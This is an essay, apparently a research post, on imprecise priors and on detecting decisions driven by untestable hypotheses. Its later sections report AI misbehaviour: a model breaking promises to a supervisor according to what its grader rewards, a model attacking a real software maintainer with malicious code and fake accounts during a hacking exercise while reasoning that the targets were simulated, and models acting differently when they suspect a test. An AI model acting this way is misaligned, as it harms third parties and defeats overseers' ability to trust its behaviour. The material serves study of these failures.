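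A better argument for exact probabilities is that skilled forecasters beat chance even on murky geopolitical questions, so their numbers must contain information that a wide range would throw away. This is a good reason to use exact numbers for events like those in forecasting tournaments. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell toward chance about five years out, and nobody can score a forecast about an untestable hypothesis.

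A range also replaces one arbitrary number with two, as a critic can point out, but the agent often doesn't need to know either end exactly. With the range from 0.5% to 2%, the bottom could be anywhere below the break-even credence of 0.99%, and the top anywhere above it, without changing the verdict. Someone who relies on a best guess near break-even has to defend it to a fraction of a percentage point. The advantage of a range is smaller when one end is close to break-even.

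An agent that leaves its options unranked must still choose one. It can decide on grounds that don't depend on the disputed hypothesis, such as a promise it has made or the interests of people it can see. Someone unable to compare the charities' effects over the next million years could still give to the bed-net charity because children are dying now. Favoring near-term effects needs a separate justification, since uncertainty about the total effects doesn't by itself make the near-term ones more important.

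### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents never have ranges. He imagines someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She will get two offers, one right after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. She knows about both in advance and learns nothing in between:

| | H is true | H is false |
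|---|---|---|
| Bet A | loses $10 | wins $15 |
| Bet B | wins $15 | loses $10 |
| Both bets | wins $5 | wins $5 |

If *h* is the probability of H, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*h*, which is positive when *h* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*h* − 10, which is positive when *h* is above 40%. Any single value of *h* meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with a single prior takes at least one bet. But suppose an agent has a set of priors that range from 10% to 80% for H. Then each bet is better than nothing under some of her priors and worse under others. The unanimity rule lets her refuse A and then B, so she can pass up the sure $5 she would get by taking both.

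Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, and pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But if her evidence is too weak to support an exact probability, it is strange for it to support an exact price. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she then accepts B. But that would be like becoming more confident of rain because one chose a raincoat.

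She could also keep her beliefs unchanged and plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga compares her with someone who was never offered A and can therefore rationally refuse B. When offered B, both have the same beliefs and the same money at stake. Since money is all they care about, he thinks the same choices must be rational for both. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not.

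Elga first listed the worst-case rule among those that let an agent refuse both bets, but he withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A worst-case agent that looks ahead sees that if it takes A, it will also take B, because adding B turns a possible expected loss of 5 into a sure gain of 5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected loss of 7.5. Taking A therefore leads to a gain of 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent takes A. However, Elga notes that such agents will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

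Looking ahead in this way doesn't help an agent that follows the unanimity rule. Once it holds A, it still can't rank accepting B against refusing it, so it can't predict which it will do. But it can apply the rule to complete plans before the first offer. Accepting both bets is $5 better than refusing both under every prior, so the agent rejects the plan of refusing both.

Michael St Jules made a similar point in July 2026, after a forum post by Grilo (2026), also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used Elga's argument to dismiss worries about cluelessness. St Jules would accept A when it is offered first, because refusing it leaves some chance of refusing both bets and accepting it leaves none. Grilo answered that a range of probabilities is supposed to leave A optional. St Jules replied that this holds only if A is the only bet on offer.

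Others deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. Levi accepted that his own rule can permit refusing both. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about rational sequences of choices. Chandler finds in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that some theories with sets of priors satisfy a slightly weaker principle than Elga's, and that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Roberts (2013) thinks, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness.

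For someone designing an agent, planning seems the best reply. Elga's objection is about what a person may rationally do when she reconsiders at the second bet, but a designer can build an agent that fixes its whole plan at the start and keeps to it. The agent must foresee which offers are coming, though. Elga stipulates that it knows this, but in practice the second offer may come as a surprise.

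### When evidence fails to narrow the set

Another objection is that an agent whose set of priors is too wide can't learn from evidence. By Huemer's formula, a set that allows every probability for a hypothesis will still allow every probability after any amount of inconclusive evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It didn't trouble Walley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that we can't expect to be useful in practice, and he pointed out that slightly narrower sets can give reasonable results.

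In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder shows that excluding extreme starting probabilities is not enough to make the priors converge as evidence accumulates. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the agent admits any prior that puts the initial probability of heads between 20% and 80%. The agent then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. One prior in the set is equivalent to having already seen 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses, so the new data lower it only from 75% to 70% (3,500 out of 5,000). After a million tosses, half of them heads, a prior equivalent to three million heads in four million earlier tosses would also be at 70%. Vallinder proves that for any value inside the initial range, some prior in the set will always end up at that value.

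Limiting the strength of the priors fixes this. If no prior may count for more than ten earlier tosses, the range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is only about 49.5% to 50.5%. But nothing the agent has observed justifies a limit of ten. Vallinder criticizes the view, which he attributes to the philosopher James Joyce, that the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. On this view, an agent that starts with no evidence would have to include so many priors that it could learn almost nothing except what its evidence logically entails. To avoid this, Vallinder suggests either accepting that the choice of set is largely subjective or adding something to the set, such as a weight for each prior that changes with the evidence.

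Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of sets of priors. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving it with rules for the set as a whole. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds the further problem that an agent's beliefs may depend on whether it thought of a new possibility before or after seeing the evidence. This matters for a designer who keeps adding hypotheses to an agent already in use.

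Vallinder thinks inertia is worse for a set than for a single prior when the evidence does bear on the question. In the coin example, each prior eventually approaches the true bias, however slowly, but the range never gets narrower than it was at the start. With T and U, a single prior has no such advantage, because evidence changes neither a credence of 1% in U nor a range from 0.5% to 2%. Inertia is therefore a reason to use a single prior for questions that evidence can answer, as Giacomini and Kitagawa did, but not for untestable hypotheses.

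### Who chooses the set

Philosophers have looked for a rule that derives the set from the evidence. Roger White described one where the set covers every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. Joyce found a counterexample. Someone draws a coin from an urn where every coin biased toward heads has a partner equally biased toward tails. The chosen coin could have any bias, yet the right credence in heads is exactly 50%. The rule also gives little help with U, since nobody knows of a chance process that decides whether a world is a simulation.

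There is also a regress. If the evidence doesn't fix a single probability, it presumably doesn't fix the exact ends of a range either, so perhaps the agent should have a set of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on practical grounds that the model should be only as complicated as the problem requires.

The set of priors could come from people. The Encyclopedia describes such a set as a kind of committee, and a company could use a real one by asking ten engineers and philosophers for their credences in U. The agent would then reject an act only if some alternative was better according to every member's credences. This at least makes the source of the set public. But a single member with an unusual view can block any ranking, so whoever picks the members has a great deal of influence. Combined with Bewley's rule, this approach also gives anyone who benefits from the status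 quo a reason to argue for a larger committee.

### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

The size of the set could also depend on the decision. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the more is at stake, the more confidence an agent should need in a probability judgment before using it. A rough guess about the weather is enough for a one-dollar bet, but a captain deciding whether to sail needs a judgment she is confident in. Hill (2022) represents this with a *confidence ranking*, a family of nested sets of priors. Higher stakes call for a larger set, because the judgments that all its priors share are the ones the agent is surest of. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the approach for policy decisions under severe uncertainty.

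The proposal works well for testable hypotheses. If the captain's most cautious range for a storm is too wide for her to decide, she can wait for a better forecast, and the range will narrow. Only a new argument could narrow the range for U.

To see what happens when U itself supplies the stakes, suppose the agent's rough range for U is 0.3% to 0.6% and its most cautious range is 0.01% to 3%. Act *a* still yields 10 under T. The table gives the unanimity rule's verdict as the payoff of *b* under U rises:

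| Payoff of *b* under U | Break-even credence | With the rough range | With the cautious range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99% | *a* | open |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | *b* | open |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | *b* | *b* |

Hill's maxim helps when the payoff is 10,000. If the agent used its rough range, it would have to do *b* based on a guess in which it has little confidence. The cautious range leaves the choice open, and under Bewley's rule the agent would stay with *a* if *a* was the status quo. At a payoff of a million, the agent has to do *b* even with the cautious range. To keep the choice open, the lowest probability in the range has to fall as fast as the payoff rises, which is roughly how Hanson's leverage penalty works. A lowest probability of zero would keep the choice open at any payoff, but then the agent would never have to act on a promise or threat under U.

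The agent also has to measure the stakes before it knows which set to use. If it counts the payoffs under every hypothesis, anyone who can attach a large enough payoff under U to an everyday choice can push the agent into its most cautious set, where it may lose rankings that rested on sound but less confident judgments about testable matters. If it counts only hypotheses above some probability, it needs a threshold, and U may have a different probability under each prior. If it leaves U out when measuring the stakes but includes it when comparing the acts, it will use the rough range at a payoff of 10,000 and do *b*. Its least reliable guess would then decide the highest-stakes choice, which Hill's maxim was meant to prevent.

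## Detecting a prior-dominated decision

Whatever decision rule an agent follows, its designer may want to know which of its choices would change under another reasonable prior, so that a person can review those first. The designer can calculate this if the agent stores its probabilities and utilities explicitly. A trained language model doesn't store them in a form people can read, so the designer has to change the model's beliefs and see whether its choices change.

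### Five tests on one choice

Take the choice between *a*, which yields 10 if T is true, and *b*, which yields 1,000 if U is true. An agent that gives U a probability of 0.5% does *a*, and an agent that gives it 2% does *b*. Five tests give these results:

| Test | U at 0.5% | U at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| U's share of the units at issue | 33% | 67% |
| Change in U's odds that reaches break-even | × 1.99 | ÷ 2.04 |
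| Smallest contamination that flips the choice | 0.49% | 50% |
| Value of perfect information | 5 | 9.8 |
| Value of the best feasible experiment on U | 0 | 0 |
| Choice after removing U | still *a* | *a* instead of *b* |

U's share is its probability times the stakes under it, divided by the sum of those products for all the hypotheses. At 2%, T favors *a* by 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and U favors *b* by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so U supplies 20 of the 29.8 units, or about 67%. If there are only two hypotheses and they favor different acts, the one with the larger share decides the choice, but if there are more, one with a tiny share can decide it. Suppose some testable hypotheses favor *a* by 100 in total, others favor *b* by 99, and U adds 2 to the case for *b*. U supplies only 1% of the 201 units, but without it the agent would do *a*, so a designer who looks only for large shares will miss close calls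 like this.

The break-even credence is 0.99% for both agents. This is between 0.5% and 2%, so the choice is prior-dominated if every prior in that range is reasonable. This test applies the definition directly and needs a range that someone can defend. Without one, the designer can still report how far each agent's credence is from break-even. Here, both are within a factor of about two. Under a universal prior, making U's program one bit shorter doubles the odds of U, which is just enough to move the first agent from *a* to *b*.

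### How much of the prior has to change

The contamination test mixes the agent's prior with whichever other prior most favors the act it rejected, and finds the smallest weight on that other prior that flips the choice. For the agent at 0.5%, the other prior is certainty that U is true. The mixture reaches break-even when

(1 − *ε*) × 0.5% + *ε* = 0.99%

which gives an *ε* of about 0.5%. For the agent at 2%, the other prior is certainty that T is true, and (1 − *ε*) × 2% falls to 0.99% only when *ε* is about 50%.

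By this test the second agent looks a hundred times as robust as the first, although the two are about equally far from break-even in odds. This happens because giving a little weight to certainty that an improbable hypothesis is true can double its probability, while halving its probability requires giving half the weight to certainty that it is false. A fairer measure is how much probability has to move from one hypothesis to the other to reach break-even, which is 0.49 percentage points for the first agent and 1.01 for the second.

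The result also depends on which hypotheses the other prior may include, as hypothesis V showed. A designer who compares two agents with this test should therefore use the same list of hypotheses for both.

### Whether information would help

Suppose the agent could learn for certain whether U is true before acting. If U has a 2% probability, the agent would do *a* in the 98% of cases where T is true and *b* in the rest, for an expected utility of 9.8 + 20 = 29.8. Without that information it does *b*, for an expected utility of 20, so perfect information is worth 9.8.

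An experiment on U is worth nothing, because every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent would do *b* whatever the result. If U were testable, a test that gave the right answer 90% of the time under either hypothesis would be worth 6.8. So when perfect information is worth a lot but the best feasible experiment is worth nothing, the agent loses expected utility to uncertainty it can't reduce. When both are worth a lot, it should run the experiment.

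The comparison also identifies threats that an agent never tests. For the agent at the two levers, being told the truth about the right-hand lever would be worth up to 0.07, but pulling it to find out carries an expected loss of at least 0.11.

Both values depend on the prior. If an agent gives U a probability of one in a million, perfect information is worth only 0.001 to it, and its designer would see nothing to worry about. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors.

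### Removing the hypothesis

If the designer deletes U, only T is left and the agent does *a*. This changes what the agent that assigns U a 2% probability does, so U determined its choice. The agent that assigns U 0.5% does *a* with or without U. Its choice is also prior-dominated, but the removal test doesn't detect this because U would change the choice only if its probability were somewhat higher.

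A designer who removes hypotheses one at a time can miss even more. Suppose the agent divides its 2% equally among four versions of U, each with a different kind of simulator. The agent still does *b* if the designer removes any one or two versions, and switches to *a* only when three are gone. The designer should therefore remove all the versions together.

Removing a hypothesis is most useful for checking whether two hypotheses cancel. Suppose the agent assigns 2% probability to U and 2% to its mirror image U′, under which *a* yields 1,000. The agent does *a*, apparently because of T. If the designer removes U′, the agent does *b*, so the original choice depended on U and U′ being closely balanced.

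For an agent that makes thousands of choices a day, calculating shares is the screening method that takes the least computation, because the agent already computes the products. Removing all the untestable hypotheses at once detects close decisions that the shares miss. The agent still needs the comparison with break-even for choices that U does not influence under the current prior but would under another reasonable one.

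### How much precision the prior adds

Statisticians have developed related checks for partial identification, where data narrow a quantity only to a range. Giacomini and Kitagawa's measure compares two intervals that have the same posterior probability, such as 95%:

prior informativeness = 1 − (width under one prior) / (width that holds for every conditional prior)

In the tram survey with an unlimited sample, the wider interval is the whole identified set, from 30% to 70%. The first analyst's interval runs from 50% to 58%, so the measure is 1 − 8/40, meaning that 80% of the apparent precision comes from her guess about the nonrespondents. For the analyst who treats every value of *m* as equally likely, the interval runs from 31% to 69% and the measure is 5%. For the analyst who treats each nonrespondent's answer as a coin toss, the measure is more than 99%.

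This measure can detect a prior that data never revise, because the wider interval lets that part of the prior vary. But it measures the prior's effect on precision, not on the decision. If the identified set ran from 52% to 70%, a majority would favor the tram under every conditional prior, even if the measure were 99%. The analyst with a measure of 5% still faces a prior-dominated choice, because reasonable priors disagree about whether most residents favor the tram.

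Finding the wider interval can take a lot of computing. Economists often search for the ends of the identified set by drawing parameter values at random and keeping those that satisfy all their assumptions. Read and Zhu cite an oil-market model in which only 16 of 5 million draws satisfied them. With too few usable draws, the search can miss the ends of the set and make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Read and Zhu's method starts with a smooth penalty for violating the assumptions, which guides the search toward acceptable values, and then reweights the draws to match the original problem. In their own oil-market example, it was about ten times as efficient. A designer who samples an agent's set of priors at random could likewise miss the one prior that changes the agent's choice.

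### Breakdown frontiers

Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it. One such conclusion is that at least half of the people who receive some treatment benefit from it. Even a randomized trial cannot establish this on its own, because nobody sees the same person both with and without the treatment. An analyst can get an exact answer by assuming that treatment was assigned at random and that it leaves everyone at the same place in the ranking of outcomes.

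Masten and Poirier relax each assumption gradually. One number measures how far the chance of treatment may depart from randomness, and another gives the share of people whose rank may change. For every pair of numbers, the data imply an identified set for the share who benefit. The *robust region* contains the pairs for which the entire set supports the conclusion, and its edge is the *breakdown frontier*. The contamination test varies only one number, so its frontier is a single point, which the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski called a breakdown point in 1995.

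Masten and Poirier tried this on data about former child soldiers' wages in northern Uganda. Weak enough conclusions held even when both assumptions failed together. Some stronger conclusions held up fairly well under changes in rank but were more fragile if recruitment was not random.

The same method applies to the agent that gives U a probability of 0.5% and does *a*. Suppose its designer is unsure of both the credence and the stakes under U. If *S* stands for those stakes, *a* is at least as good as *b* whenever *u* is no more than 10/(10 + *S*):

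| Stakes under U | Highest credence in U at which *a* is still best |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.96% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% |
| 1,400 | 0.71% |
| 1,990 | 0.50% |

With stakes of 1,000, *a* is still best even if the credence is as high as 0.8%, and with a credence of 0.5%, it is still best even if the stakes are as high as 1,400. But *b* could be better if the credence is 0.8% and the stakes are 1,400, which tests that vary one number at a time would miss.

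A breakdown frontier also works for a prior that data never revise, because the designer changes the assumption directly instead of waiting for evidence to change it. In Masten and Poirier's setting, more data give a better estimate of where the frontier lies but don't show which side of it the truth is on, so the designer still has to judge which assumptions are reasonable.

### Power-scaling

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) offers a quicker check for people who fit statistical models. The analyst raises the prior to a power *α* close to 1 and measures how much the posterior moves. A power above 1 strengthens the prior, and a power below 1 weakens it. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood, where changing the power is roughly like having more or less data. Neither step requires refitting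 the model, because reweighting the existing posterior samples gives the new results.

The combination of the two results suggests a diagnosis:

- If the posterior moves with the likelihood but not with the prior, the data dominate.
- If it moves with both, the prior and the data probably conflict.
- If it moves with the prior and hardly at all with the likelihood, the data say little about the quantity.

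Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They had given every coefficient the same prior, which was accidentally strict for the wrist coefficient because wrists vary much less than waists. When they rescaled the priors to fit the spread of each measurement, their estimate of the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86. Data can also be uninformative, as when a researcher expects a condition to affect one person in 1,000 and finds no cases among 100 people.

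Scaling the likelihood doesn't change the odds between T and U, because both hypotheses give the data the same probability. Scaling the prior raises the odds to the power *α*. If an agent gives U a probability of 2%, its odds are 1 to 49. With an *α* of 2, the odds become 1 to 2,401 and U's probability falls to 0.04%. With an *α* of 1/2, the odds become 1 to 7 and U's probability rises to 12.5%. The agent's choice flips at an *α* of about 1.18. The diagnosis that U's probability depends on the prior and not on the data is therefore correct.

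However, the method can miss a prior that data never revise, in three ways:

- A flat prior stays flat at any power. If the agent gave T and U 50% each, nothing would move and no warning would appear, although the evidence supports 50% no better than 2%.
- Power-scaling can't move the center of a bell curve. The first tram analyst expects 60% of nonrespondents to favor the tram. Halving or doubling *α* changes her probability of a majority to 92% or 99.8%, so her conclusion looks safe. The second analyst, who expects 40%, reaches the opposite conclusion.
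- In models with several layers of priors, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top layer. If an analyst splits the tram prior in two, the top layer is the prior for what the survey can reveal, and the conditional prior stays as it was.

An analyst can get around the last problem by scaling the conditional prior. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that the absence of a warning doesn't prove robustness. They also tell analysts not to keep adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. A designer who wants an agent to pass its checks would be just as tempted to do this.

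### Changing what a model believes about its grader

All of these methods need explicit probabilities. A language model has no list of hypotheses, and the credence it reports may not be the one it acts on. The closest case researchers have studied is a model's beliefs about whether and how someone is grading or testing it. A model often can't determine this from the information it has, and the answer can affect which act is best.

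In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, both kinds of model act the same, so a developer cannot tell them apart just by watching them.

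To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite, while the other copy's documents swap the two. The documents described what each party wanted but not how models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize a test. In one example, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

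An earlier version of the method described only one party's wishes, and it failed because changing one of the model's beliefs also changed another. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, so it adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposite wishes blocks this inference.

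The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers blame weak training, which is plausible because the model before this training already leaned toward the grader. Even so, a small gap between parties is hard to interpret.

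They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
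|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests responded far more to the grader than the original did, with an average gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

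The gap between the copies is more informative than the rates themselves. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both contained so much about honesty. The late version originally broke promises at a rate close to 87%, which suggests it already acted as if the grader rewarded finishing the task.

This method works like the removal test, but for a model whose prior nobody can read. It shows whether a belief affects a choice, but not the break-even credence, because the documents push the belief strongly one way or the other. In the T/U example, every agent does *a* when U's probability is 0 and *b* when it is 1, so a large gap between the copies' choices does not by itself show that a choice is prior-dominated. To show that, the designer would need to compare a copy whose credence in U is 0.5% with one whose credence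 is 2%, and the method doesn't control credences that finely.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

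Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", so one explanation was that it attacked because it believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. Because a model on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary, they could restart it from the summary written just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the responses to its commands. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

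After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

The model made the same choice whichever hypothesis its answers favored, so the attack does not look like a prior-dominated decision. If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attacks, the additions should have reduced them. A direct instruction had far more effect than information about who would be harmed. A designer who relied on the model's answers would have expected the model to stop attacking after a few additions.

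The belief that the maintainer was simulated seems to have served more as a justification for carrying on with the task. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. A human who used the assistant would have had the same file, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers consider evidence of motivated reasoning.

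Five of the other six models in these replays also often attacked when they said that attacking would harm real people. But the size of this discrepancy between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Editing the summary may also have changed more than one belief. Mythos 5 noticed contradictions between the additions and the rest of its summary, and repeated assurances that everything was real might suggest a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it so often thought the replay was simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing whether it behaves as its developers intend.

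### Suspicion of being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and the three newer Claude models among them in 1% or fewer.

Those newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of its runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterward. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that biased reasoning has become less common in its models. It credits changes in training and offers some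 evidence for this, but it could not find a single root cause of the original problem.

Suspicion of being tested continues to grow in newer models. For its November 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated situations. The tools linked the idea of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

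*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card hardly estimates how this suspicion changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is more dangerous than one that notices tests and behaves well anyway. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method to study other tendencies that a model's awareness of being tested would hide. A developer could train one copy of the model to believe that a kind of task is always a test and another to believe that it never is, then compare their behavior. The training documents would have to avoid suggesting how the tester wants the model to behave, or the training would change two beliefs at once.

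A model that suspects it is being tested is often right. All the replays and invented exercises were simulated. But a test can still have real consequences. Mythos 5 was in a test when it attacked a real person. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

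The break-even credence shows how confident a model should be before it acts on such a suspicion. Suppose an attack is worth 1 if everyone involved is simulated and costs 1,000 if a real person is on the other end. The model should attack only if it is more than 99.9% sure of the simulation. A model that is 95% sure, for good reasons, should still refrain. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, similarly advise it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". (In AISI's exercises, the attack was also out of scope if everyone was simulated.)

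The hypothesis that a situation is a test is also partly testable. In the invented exercises, Mythos 5 once reasoned that a genuine security certificate proved it had reached the real GitHub, the website that hosts the code. In another passage, it concluded that the site's responses were made up. Claude Opus 5 considered whether the result of a certificate check was fake. A tester who controls the response to every command can fake the result of any check, so a thorough enough test is hard to distinguish from a real situation while it is happening.

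The developer, however, knows which runs were tests. It can count how often the model's suspicions were correct and use that record to decide how much suspicion is reasonable. Nobody has such a record for the hypothesis that the whole world is a simulation.
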